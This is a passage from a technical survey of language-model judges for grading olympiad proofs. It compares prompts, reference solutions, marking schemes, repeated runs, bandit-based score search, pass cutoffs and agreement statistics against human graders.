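A reference solution is less useful, and can even mislead, when the solver uses a different method. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which ProofAutoGrader gave 0 to a solution that a human had marked 6. The solver's method appeared in neither the reference solution nor the guidelines. It relied on a lemma about circles that pass through a fixed point C and meet three fixed lines through C again at X, P and Q. The lemma stated that the tangent at X always has the same direction.

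The lemma is false as written, because tilting the circle at C also turns the tangent at X. The solver left out the condition that the segment PQ keeps a fixed direction. With that condition, all the circles are scaled copies of one another with C as the center of scaling, so their tangents at X are parallel and the lemma follows. The human grader treated the omission as a small, repairable slip. The judge correctly found that the lemma was false, but concluded that the whole argument failed.

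The judge could not have determined from the reference solution how serious the omission was. It had to decide whether a lemma similar to the false one was true, which required understanding the new argument without relying on the reference.

Partial credit raises the same difficulty, since a scheme that follows the official solution may fail to credit progress made by other methods. Ma and colleagues' annotators noticed this with a 2024 USEMO problem. The official scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the solver had proved, by whatever method, while the schemes that language models wrote gave points for steps of the official solution.

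Some small models grade less accurately when given a reference solution, even when the solution being graded follows the expected route. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with human graders when they had neither document. These models often couldn't follow the reference solution, and invented content when using it.

### Strict and flexible instructions

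Researchers can also tell a judge how closely to follow the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues tried three prompts, giving the judge both documents each time. The *flexible* prompt presents the scheme as advice. If a solution uses another valid method, the judge should match the solution's steps to items in the scheme that play the same role and give the same points. The *strict* prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme as written, and the *basic* prompt gives little guidance either way.

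Each cell below shows the mean absolute error, with the bias in brackets.

| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Basic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.964 (−0.01) | 1.095 (−0.30) | 1.039 (+0.17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 (+0.63) | 1.231 (+0.32) | 1.424 (+0.83) |
| o4-mini | 1.367 (+0.76) | 1.266 (+0.40) | 1.360 (+0.72) |

Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by about a third of a point, which helped Gemini and o4-mini but hurt o3. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer rules. The biases suggest a simpler explanation, that Gemini and o4-mini had been too generous and o3 hadn't.

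The difference in instructions also explains most of the apparent harm from adding the reference solution in the earlier table. Five of the six judges had a larger error with both documents than with the marking scheme alone, but the prompt for the scheme alone was strict, while the prompt for both documents was flexible. When both prompts are strict, adding the reference solution changes the error by less than 0.1 points for each of the three judges with figures. By the same reasoning, the drop in o3's error from 1.069 to 0.964 probably came more from its freedom to credit other methods than from the reference solution.

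The prompt's wording can matter far more for a weaker judge. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B three prompts from earlier work. With a general-purpose prompt, only 18.3% of the proofs it passed were correct. With a strict prompt from a system for solving olympiad problems, 57.6% were correct, but the judge missed 13% of the correct proofs, up from almost none. After the researchers trained the model on human-graded proofs, two of the prompts gave similar results, with about 54% and 50% of the passed proofs correct.

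A label such as "strict" can misdescribe a prompt. *QED-Nano* (2026) compares five grading prompts and prints one under the name "ProofBench (Strict)". That prompt tells the judge that it must follow the marking scheme, but then calls the scheme advisory and allows different techniques.

### Deriving a marking scheme from several solutions

If the trouble is that the reference takes the wrong route, one remedy is to collect several references and use the closest. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, built a judge that works this way. They gathered correct solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics and divided the grading into five calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

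1. Sort the reference solutions into groups that use similar methods.
2. Find the group closest to the solution under review.
3. Break a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide the 7 points among the main ideas, with rules for the smaller steps.
5. Look for errors in the solution, including contradictions with the reference, and score it against the new scheme.

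For example, if some forum solutions use induction and others a counting argument, RefGrader grades an induction proof with a scheme for induction proofs. The first, third and fourth calls don't depend on the solution being graded, so researchers can run them once per problem and reuse the results. The method still needs a published solution that takes the same approach as the one being graded. It also produces the kind of scheme Chen dislikes, in which the 7 points are split into parts and added up.

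The researchers tested it on two sets of solutions. One came from MathArena, which publishes expert-graded solutions by language models to recent contest problems. The other contained 90 solutions to candidate problems for past IMOs. The team graded these on a four-point scale and converted the grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7. They also tried two other ways of dividing the points. One gave more points to ideas that are harder to think of, and the other gave points for reaching intermediate results, or milestones. The figures are mean absolute errors.

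| Method | MathArena | IMO candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Five steps, plain scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Five steps, points by difficulty of idea | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Five steps, points by milestone | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Five steps, difficulty and milestones | 1.50 | 1.36 |

On the MathArena set, the single-call judge was off by 2.32 points, mainly because it almost never gave less than 3. A judge that gave every solution the average score would have been off by only 1.87. The single-call judge could still separate complete solutions from incomplete ones, so its scores were more useful than this comparison suggests, but it could not measure partial progress.

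As in Ma and colleagues' study, a marking scheme helped the judge more than a reference solution did. This time the human graders had not used the judge's schemes, so the result is better evidence that a scheme is useful in itself.

### Repeated runs

A judge may give the same solution different scores on different runs, so researchers often run it several times and combine the results. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times with both documents and flexible instructions. A single run had a mean absolute error of 0.981 on average. Using the mean of the five scores reduced this to 0.940, and using the median reduced it to 0.926. They named the resulting judge ProofGrader.

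The median also put 77.7% of scores within one point of the expert's, compared with 69.7% for the mean. The difference is largely because the mean can be a fraction. If the expert gives 5 and the five runs give 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the median of 6 is within one point of the expert's score, but the mean of 6.2 is not.

These gains are small next to the 0.7 points that o3 gained from the two documents. Repetition removes only the errors that vary between runs, so five runs won't correct a step that the judge misreads in the same way every time. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from averaging repeated runs for most of their methods.

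Averaging several runs helps noisier judges more. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reuses RefGrader's procedure with a small model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B. In a single run, about 8 of the model's 90 grades were far from the human ones, too many for a single run to be usable. The average of five runs was as good as the published version of RefGrader.

### Second looks

Ma and colleagues also tried a two-step method, in which the judge first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors, then uses that list to choose a score from 0 to 7. The grading error fell from 1.367 to 1.245 for o4-mini and from 1.357 to 1.299 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.964 to 1.065 for o3. The method also made all three judges harsher, so it may have helped the weaker two, as strict instructions did, by correcting their leniency.

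In a three-step version, the judge graded the proof, criticised its own grading and then gave a final verdict. o3's error fell from 1.107 to 1.055 after the criticism and then stayed about the same, while o4-mini's rose slightly, from 1.400 to 1.424. Even at its lowest, o3's error was still higher than the 0.964 it had achieved in one ordinary call.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that judging each step of a proof separately and combining the verdicts did not help either.

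### Searching over the eight possible scores

Ospanov and colleagues assume that assessing a proposed score is easier than producing one. In their method, MABGrader, a model writes a justification for each of the eight scores from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a referee and rates how fair a justification is, from 1 to 5. The program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

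The researchers treat the choice of which scores to examine more closely as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the machines' payouts must divide a limited number of plays between those that have paid well and those that are still largely untested. Here each possible score is a machine, and a play is one rating by the referee. This avoids comparing every score with every other, which would take many calls and waste most of them on scores that are clearly wrong.

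MABGrader first tries each score once. After that, in round t, it picks the score g with the highest value of

average reward of g + c · √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has already tried g. The first term favours scores whose justifications have earned good ratings. The second is a bonus for scores with few ratings, and it shrinks each time the program tries that score. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts. The researchers used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds, which leaves eight rounds after the initial eight.

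Suppose the referee's first ratings give a reward of 0.75 to a score of 2, 0.5 to a score of 3, and less to all the others. In round 9, every score has the same bonus, so the program tries 2 again. If the new reward is only 0.5, the average for 2 drops to 0.625 and its bonus to about 0.38, which gives it a total of about 1.00 in round 10. The score of 3 has been tried only once, so it has a larger bonus, about 0.54. Its total is 1.04, and the program tries it next. A score of 7 with a reward of 0 would total only 0.54, so the program wouldn't try it again. Over the rounds, the search should settle on the score with the strongest justification.

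The paper reports that MABGrader improved agreement by 26.4% over ProofGrader and reduced grading error by 14%. These figures match the average relative gains of four judges over ProofGrader's prompt with a majority vote of 16 runs. The judges' individual results are more informative than these averages.

| Judge | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
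| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

MABGrader did not improve the best judge's agreement. The other three judges had been too lenient by more than a point, and MABGrader removed most of that leniency, although it made Qwen too harsh. Having to argue for low scores as well as high ones may explain the correction. The test used only the 48 solutions in Trojan-Bench, so the exact gains are uncertain. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the referee assesses each justification against them.

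### Judges in 2026

Since Ma and colleagues' study, judge models have changed more than the prompts. Grayzel's comparison used the four-score prompt from 2025 with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that comparison, raising the reasoning effort made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B but almost none to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's pass/fail decisions were equally good at its default setting, which cost a quarter as much.

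*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train an olympiad solver, grades proofs with a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model scores the proof from 0 to 7 using the same prompt. If the scores differ by at most two points, the lowest one counts. If they differ by more, each judge reads the others' assessments and grades again, and the lowest of the new scores counts. The procedure comes from MathArena and is designed to favour harsh verdicts.

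Changing the judge can move scores even when the prompt and marking scheme stay the same. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same solutions 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older model gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at 0, but it was also less likely to give a 7. The human grades were closer to the newer model's on every measure. If researchers graded one solver with Gemini 2.5 Pro and another with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first would gain about a third of a point per problem for reasons unrelated to its proofs.

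## What a cutoff of six separates

When researchers reduce scores to pass or fail, a judge's leniency matters only if it changes a fail to a pass. With a cutoff of six, raising a score from 5 to 6 does this, but raising it from 2 to 3 has no effect. The cutoff therefore determines which grading errors affect the result and what a pass can mean.

Grayzel passes every solution with at least 6 points and calls this the decision that matters most for later uses of the scores. The paper doesn't explain the choice of 6. The researchers who measured how often right answers come with valid proofs used other standards. Dekoninck and colleagues, for example, used a cutoff of 5.

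There is still a reasonable case for six, based on two claims. The first is that graders give a 6 only to sound solutions. Under both contest custom and the ProofAutoGrader prompt, a 6 is for solutions with only small faults. If graders follow this standard, a cutoff of six separates sound solutions from those with more serious faults.

The other claim is that few solutions score close to 6. Graders often differ by a point, so a cutoff in a crowded part of the scale would make many verdicts depend on who did the grading. If nearly all solutions score either 7 or close to 0, a one-point disagreement will rarely change the verdict.

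Both claims are partly true. A real marking scheme shows where the trouble starts.

### A worked example: USAMO 2025 Problem 2

The four-part marking scheme shown earlier is for this problem. Let P be a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients and no repeated roots, with P(0) ≠ 0, and let k be a positive integer smaller than n. Suppose every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

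The reference solution that Ma and colleagues print is a proof by contradiction that starts by assuming all the roots are real. Its steps match the items in the scheme.

1. *Reduction (1 point).* Choose any k + 1 of the roots and multiply the corresponding factors. The product divides P, so its divisors of degree k also have a zero coefficient. It is therefore enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. *Pigeonhole (2 points).* Write P(x) = (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ), and let Pᵢ be P without the factor x + rᵢ. The first and last coefficients of Pᵢ are not zero, so one of the n − 2 coefficients between them must be. There are n of these polynomials and only n − 2 positions, so two of them, say P₁ and P₂, have a zero coefficient at the same power xᵐ.
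3. *Neighbouring zeros (2 points).* Let Q be P without either of the factors x + r₁ and x + r₂, and let bₘ and bₘ₋₁ be its coefficients of xᵐ and xᵐ⁻¹. Since P₁ = (x + r₂)Q and P₂ = (x + r₁)Q, both r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ are zero. Subtracting gives (r₂ − r₁)bₘ = 0. The roots are different, so bₘ = 0, and then bₘ₋₁ = 0 too.
4. *Lemma (2 points).* A polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct can't have two neighbouring zero coefficients. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of such a polynomial also has only real, distinct roots, and so do the later derivatives. But after m − 1 differentiations of Q, the constant term and the coefficient of x are both zero, so 0 is a repeated root. This is the contradiction.

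The scheme also caps the total score of solutions with certain faults. A solution that doesn't justify the reduction can get at most 6, one with a flawed lemma at most 5, and one that stops after the pigeonhole step at most 3. A solution with a minor gap, such as never using the fact that r₁ and r₂ are different, loses one point. Checking specific examples earns nothing.

| Solution | Score | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 6 | Cutoff 7 |
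| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete proof | 7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete, but the reduction has no justification | 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same, and never uses r₁ ≠ r₂ | 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Complete up to the lemma, whose proof is flawed | 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Stops after the pigeonhole step | 3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Specific examples only | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

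Of the two solutions that scored 5, one needs two extra remarks, each a line or two long, and most mathematicians would call it sound. The other has no valid ending, because the contradiction depends on the lemma. A cutoff of six fails both, and no other cutoff would separate them because they have the same score.

A solution can also pass or fail depending on whether the grader calls its proof of the lemma "partial" or "flawed". The scheme gives 1 point for a partial proof, which would bring an otherwise complete solution to 6. If the grader calls the same proof flawed, the solution can get only 5. When a proof has a gap, it is not always clear which word applies.

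### What graders mean by a 6 and a 5

Chen's marking schemes show similar differences between problems. In the 2021 USEMO problem about the divisors of 2ⁿ − 1, one solution uses the facts that 2ʳ − 1 is a square only when r = 1 and that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3. A student who states these facts without proof or with an incorrect proof gets 6 instead of 7.

That is reasonable for a human grader, because both proofs are short. When r is at least 2, 2ʳ − 1 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and no square does. If 2ʳ + 1 = s², then 2ʳ = (s − 1)(s + 1), so s − 1 and s + 1 are powers of two that differ by 2. The only such powers are 2 and 4, so r = 3.

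A judge with the ProofAutoGrader prompt may reach a different verdict. Under that prompt, a solution with unjustified claims cannot get a 6 unless the problem's guidelines allow such claims. Grayzel's judges did not see the guidelines, so if they had applied the general definitions literally to the USEMO solution, they would have given it at most a 1 and wrongly failed it.

Whether a solution with several small faults passes also depends on how the marking scheme combines deductions. In the 2021 scheme only the largest deduction counts, so a solution with three different one-point faults still gets 6 and passes. In Chen's scheme for a 2019 algebra problem the deductions add up, so a wrong answer together with a minor error lowers the score to 5, which fails.

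A 5 is harder to interpret than a 6. In the 2019 algebra scheme, a complete solution gets 5 if it has an error that is more significant but easy to fix. In a geometry scheme from the same contest, a student gets 5 for deriving that two lines are perpendicular but not finishing the solution. A solution that would be complete but gives no justification for one step gets 4.

A 6 is a fairly reliable sign of a sound solution, because faults that lose a single point are usually repairable, but a 5 is a less reliable sign of an unsound one. A cutoff of six is therefore cautious. It should pass few solutions with serious faults, but it will also reject some that an expert could fix quickly. This suits a researcher who mainly wants to avoid crediting correct answers that lack a proof.

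### How many solutions lie near the line

Contest tradition suggests that few solutions score in the middle of the scale. *How To Write Proofs* (Chen, 2020) lists 7, 1 and 0 as the default scores, so even a 6 is an exception. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron system officially earned 7 points on each of four problems at the 2026 IMO and 1 point on each of the other two. Any cutoff from 2 to 7 would have passed the same four solutions.

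The researchers let the system continue after the contest, and it found a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave that proof 4 points.

The Open Proof Corpus offers some indirect evidence that borderline cases are uncommon. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders flag a verdict as uncertain, for example when a nearly correct proof contained a subtle error. The graders flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs. When two graders disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked an error, rather than because they had different standards for accepting a proof.

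Scores in the middle of the scale are much more common in ProofBench. Grayzel counts 122 of its 435 human scores between 2 and 5 and 94 at 6 or 7, which leaves 219 at 0 or 1.

| Human score | Solutions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 219 | 50% |
| 2–5 | 122 | 28% |
| 6–7 | 94 | 22% |

More solutions received middle scores than passed. Each of the three models wrote one solution per problem, so this isn't a result of choosing solutions by their scores. It is probably partly because ProofBench's marking schemes add up points for separate steps, as the one for USAMO Problem 2 does.

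Such schemes don't always produce scores in the middle of the scale. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct USAMO proofs, they penalised faults in fundamental steps more heavily. They note that a gap in a fundamental step typically loses points on other items too, which puts the score well below the cutoff.

In IMO-GradingBench, roughly 14% to 27% of solutions have human scores from 2 to 5. This estimate is based on a footnote in which Luong and colleagues calculate that a perfect judge limited to the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7 would still have an average error of 3.9%, or about 0.27 points out of 7. The judge's only errors are one point when the human score is 2 or 5, and two points when it is 3 or 4. Across 1,000 solutions, the errors add up to about 273 points, which would take about 137 solutions if every error were two points and 273 if every error were one point.

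Many of these are probably just below the cutoff. Luong and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of solutions in four categories: 7, 4–6, 1–3 and 0. That implies about 250 solutions in each category, so about 500 with 4 points or more. Humans gave 341 solutions at least 6, so about 160 should have a 4 or 5, and only about 90 should have exactly 6. These figures are approximate, and because the team balanced the set on purpose, they don't show how often models write such solutions.

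Even the traditional pattern doesn't favour a cutoff of six. Scores of 3 and 4 are the rare ones, so a researcher who wanted the cutoff where the fewest solutions score would set it at 4 or 5. A cutoff of six splits the group of essentially correct solutions. What graders mean by a six is therefore a better argument for the cutoff than the number of solutions that score near it.

Human graders are not precise enough to make that split reliably. The two annotators of Trojan-Bench gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and differed by exactly one point on another 27%. Ospanov and colleagues also had two experts check 50 proofs into which a language model had inserted errors. They never differed by more than a point, but gave the same score only 51% of the time.

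With a cutoff of six, a one-point difference between graders changes the verdict only when one gives a 5 and the other a 6. Both sets also have unusually many proofs with intermediate scores, because the researchers designed the errors to produce a range of scores. In ordinary sets, the verdict should depend on the grader less often than these figures might suggest.

Luong and colleagues see this subjectivity as a reason to use a fine scale. Graders have to decide whether a claim is justified well enough, and on a fine scale that decision may lower the score by only one point. With a cutoff of six, the same decision can determine whether a solution gets a 6 and passes or gets a 5 and fails.

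### Five, six or seven

Researchers have used each of the three highest scores as a cutoff. The guide for the Open Proof Corpus graders was INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*. INSAIT is a research institute in Sofia where several of the corpus's creators work. Its guide tells graders to accept a solution even if it would earn only "5+/7 points" in a full grading. It lists three kinds of fault that cost one point:

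- a small miscalculation that is easy to fix
- a missing edge case that is easy to settle
- a skipped step that follows without much work

A solution can therefore contain two such faults and still count as correct.

The grading form assigns scores of 6 and 7 to correct solutions and 0 and 1 to incorrect ones, with no scores in between. Someone who saw only the form might conclude that the corpus uses a cutoff of six, but the written instruction sets the cutoff at five, so a grader who thinks a solution deserves 5 has to record it as correct.

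In some ways, the INSAIT guide is stricter than its cutoff suggests. Graders must reject a solution that leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method. They must also reject one that extends a pattern without proof, or that calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. Under Chen's 2021 scheme, a student can state an auxiliary fact without proof and still get 6. An INSAIT grader might reject the same solution, because the models had clear instructions not to skip steps. Two studies with different cutoffs may therefore differ less, or more, in strictness than their cutoffs suggest.

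*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts only a 7 as correct on IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. It studies judges that answer "correct" or "incorrect" without a reference solution or marking scheme, as a mathematician must when checking new work. A cutoff of seven suits checking new work because readers want to know whether a proof needs any repair.

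Their most accurate system for small models applies this standard by voting. It makes 12 calls to the judge model and accepts a proof if at least eight of them rate it correct. Five of the calls use the same prompt, which asks for a score from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counts as a vote to accept. The other seven use more specialised prompts, some of which allow small gaps that are trivial to fill. If all five scoring calls give a proof a 6, it can get at most seven votes, so it fails.

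Naik and colleagues also repeated their analysis of IMO-GradingBench with a cutoff of six. Accuracy and consistency shifted for most models, because proofs with minor deductions moved from incorrect to correct. The voting system remained effective under both cutoffs.

Luong and colleagues don't use a single cutoff for IMO-GradingBench. Their four categories put scores of 4, 5 and 6 together as "almost correct".

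| Rule | Score of 7 | Score of 6 | Score of 5 | Score of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSAIT | Correct | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Grayzel | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Naik and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Luong and colleagues | Correct | Almost correct | Almost correct | Almost correct |

The cutoff can change a pass rate a great deal, so a pass rate means little unless the study states its cutoff. On IMO-GradingBench, about 25% of solutions would pass with a cutoff of seven, 34% pass with six, and about 50% would if "almost correct" counted as a pass. The 25% and 50% again assume the four categories are equal in size.

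### Judges that can't give a 4 or 5

Many judges have fewer scores to choose from than human graders. Grayzel's prompt, like the original ProofAutoGrader prompt, limits scores to 0, 1, 6 and 7. For a judge that follows it, every cutoff from 2 to 6 gives the same verdicts, because the judge never gives a score between 1 and 6. Changing the cutoff within that range affects only which *human* scores count as passes.

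The judge has no good option when a human would give a solution 4 or 5. A score of 6 is closer to the human's but wrongly passes the solution, while a score of 1 correctly fails it but is further away. If the human score is 5, a 6 is one point off and a 1 is four points off. If the human score is 4, the errors are two points and three points.

This effect accounts for most of the false passes in Grayzel's strictest setting, in which a solution passes only if three inexpensive judges all pass it. On the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, this rule produced 45 false passes. Humans had given 32 of those solutions a 4 or 5. The other 13, which humans had scored 3 or lower, were only about 4% of the roughly 310 solutions that passed.

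Grayzel calls much of this a scale artifact. That fairly describes how far apart the scores were, but the four-score scale doesn't force a judge to round up. If about 160 solutions had human scores of 4 or 5, then 32 of them passed under the unanimity rule and about 128 failed, which means at least one judge chose 0 or 1 in roughly four cases out of five. The prompt's strict definition of a 6 may explain these low scores.

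These numbers also give some support to a cutoff of six for this kind of judge. If a human score of 4 or more counted as a pass and the judges' verdicts stayed the same, the 32 false passes would become correct, but about 128 other solutions would become false fails. Agreement with the human graders would fall from 87.9% to about 78%. Even if the estimate of 160 solutions with a 4 or 5 is well off, six gives better agreement as long as the true number is above 64.

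A stronger judge limited to the same four scores has to make the same choice. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 false passes without showing it the earlier scores. It failed 15 of them, as the humans had, giving each a 0 or 1. Those scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.9 points.

The rounding also limits how accurate the scores can be. On ProofBench, even a perfect judge limited to four scores would be off by one or two points on each of the 122 solutions in the middle of the scale, an average error of between 0.28 and 0.56 points over all 435 solutions. For comparison, Ma and colleagues' best judge, which could use the whole scale, had a mean absolute error of 0.926. A judge with all eight scores can avoid rounding by giving a 4 or 5, although it can still misjudge a solution by one point at the pass mark.

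Researchers also count grading errors differently. If a model gives a 6 to a solution that a human marked 4, Grayzel counts it as a false pass, but Luong and colleagues count the grade as correct in their accuracy measure because both scores fall in the "almost correct" category.

### Differences that the cutoff leaves out

A proof can pass whether it is perfect or needs a repair. The geometry solution described earlier, which contained a lemma that was false because it lacked a condition, got 6 from a human grader and so would pass. The flaw hardly matters for a contest result, but it matters more if someone wants to reuse the lemma.

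Proof Repair, one of the prompts that Naik and colleagues tested, checks for this difference. It tells the judge to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if the judge can name any specific change the proof needs. A judge that followed the prompt closely would reject most solutions worth 6.

Failed solutions vary even more. In the 2021 USEMO problem, a student who writes only the correct list of numbers gets 0, and one who also proves that n must be 6 or a prime power gets 3. Both fail, although the first may have guessed and the second has done a substantial part of the work.

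Similarly, one solver of the functional equation for g(x) = 5x might try only linear functions, as o3 did, while another might complete everything except the proof that B = 0. Both answers count as coincidental, but the second solver did not guess, so it would be wrong to describe every right answer with a failing proof as a guess.

The cutoff doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones either. In the 2019 algebra problem, a student who forgets a ± sign in an otherwise complete solution loses only one point and still passes. Under the 2021 scheme, a solution whose only mistake is leaving n = 1 off the list loses no points, so it would pass even with a cutoff of seven.

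Researchers who want to count right answers supported by a sound argument therefore need to check the answer separately, as Petrov and colleagues do in ProofRank. This adds little work, because answer grading is already very accurate. The solution that omits n = 1 would then pass as a proof but not count as a right answer.

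## How closely judges agree with human graders

Two studies of how well judges match human graders measured different things, so their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Luong and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.96 between ProofAutoGrader and human experts. Ospanov and colleagues tested newer judges, and none matched the human scores as closely as two human graders matched each other.

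### Measures of agreement

*Pass agreement* is the share of solutions on which the judge and the human make the same pass/fail decision. It can make a useless judge look good when humans fail most solutions. Grayzel compared judges on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, of which humans had passed only 57. A program that fails every solution without reading it would have a pass agreement of 71.5%. On ProofBench, where humans passed a smaller share, the same program would reach 78.4%.

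*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what one would expect if the judge passed the same number of solutions but picked them at random. Grayzel's results for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench make a good example. The published rates imply these counts:

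| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 277 | 63 | 340 |
| Judge fails | 64 | 596 | 660 |
| Total | 341 | 659 | 1,000 |

The judge and the humans agree on 277 + 596 = 873 solutions, so pass agreement is 0.873. If the judge had picked its 340 passes at random, both sides would pass 0.340 × 0.341 = 11.6% of the solutions and both would fail 0.660 × 0.659 = 43.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.551, and

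kappa = (0.873 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.72.

For the program that fails everything, agreement and chance agreement are both 0.659, so its kappa is 0.

This version of kappa uses only the pass/fail decisions. Quadratic weighted kappa, introduced earlier, uses the whole scale. It equals

1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance),

where the chance figure comes from pairing every human score with every judge score. In the earlier example, the expert gave three solutions 7, 1 and 0, and the judge gave them 6, 3 and 1. The squared gaps are 1, 4 and 1, which average 2. Over all nine possible pairings the average is 14.2, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 2/14.2 = 0.86.

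Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human's. It is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the same example it is 0.96.

Correlation does not measure leniency. Suppose a human gives three solutions 0, 2 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though every score is three points too high and the judge passes a solution that the human failed. The weighted kappa is only 0.37.

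### How closely human graders agree with each other

Human graders disagree too, so researchers usually call a judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes this standard practice.

On Trojan-Bench, the two annotators' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89. The annotators often gave different scores, but they were more than two points apart on only about three of the 48 solutions. On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues found that before discussing their differences, experts who graded the same solution were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

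For pass/fail decisions, the best figure for agreement between human graders is 90.4%, from the Open Proof Corpus. About 43% of the proofs in that corpus are correct. If the share is similar among the proofs with two graders, 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80.

A judge that agrees with a single human grader on 90% of proofs is about as accurate as one careful human, but it could still improve. If each human grader is wrong about 5% of the time, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, a judge that never made a mistake would agree with a single grader on about 95% of proofs.

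Agreement also depends on what graders are asked. Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the same answers to 18 research-level problems. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Two people guessing at random on a yes/no question would agree half the time. The extra graders knew less about each problem than its usual grader did, so the usual grades are probably more reliable than these rates suggest.

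### Agreement on pass or fail

Grayzel gave five judges the reference solution but no marking scheme. The table shows the results on the sample of 200. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the solutions matches the human ranking, with both rankings based on scores.

| Judge | Pass agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
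| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 0.840 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Fail everything | 0.715 | 0 | – |

The sample is too small to rank the leading judges, since each judge's pass agreement is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Grayzel therefore asked the narrower question of whether the cheap open models could be more than five points worse than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

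GPT-OSS-120B was two points ahead of Claude, with a 90% interval from two points behind to six points ahead, so a five-point deficit is unlikely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also passed this test against both expensive models. Gemma-4-31B failed it, scoring about six points behind Claude. The 200 solutions cover only 30 problems, and a judge that misinterprets one problem may misgrade several solutions to it. Grayzel repeated the test using problems instead of individual solutions as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

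GPT-OSS's first place was partly luck. Its score of 0.875 was the best of four runs, which averaged 0.851. On the full set of 1,000 solutions it scored 0.842, behind DeepSeek's 0.873. The three cheap judges had kappas of 0.60 to 0.72 on the full set and 0.61 to 0.73 on ProofBench, though they ranked in a different order. Grayzel did not run the two expensive models on the full set. The expensive models' advantage in rank correlation may also be due to the small sample, because the cheap judges reached 0.70 to 0.74 on the full set.

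These kappas are below the 0.80 estimated for human graders in the Open Proof Corpus, but the solutions and the cutoff are different. Dekoninck and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving judges 292 proofs from the corpus, with no reference solution. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them in a single run and on 90.8% by majority vote over five runs. By this measure, a 2025 model was already about as good as a second human grader. GPT-4.1 agreed on only 61.4%, which is worse than failing every proof, since 64% of them were incorrect.

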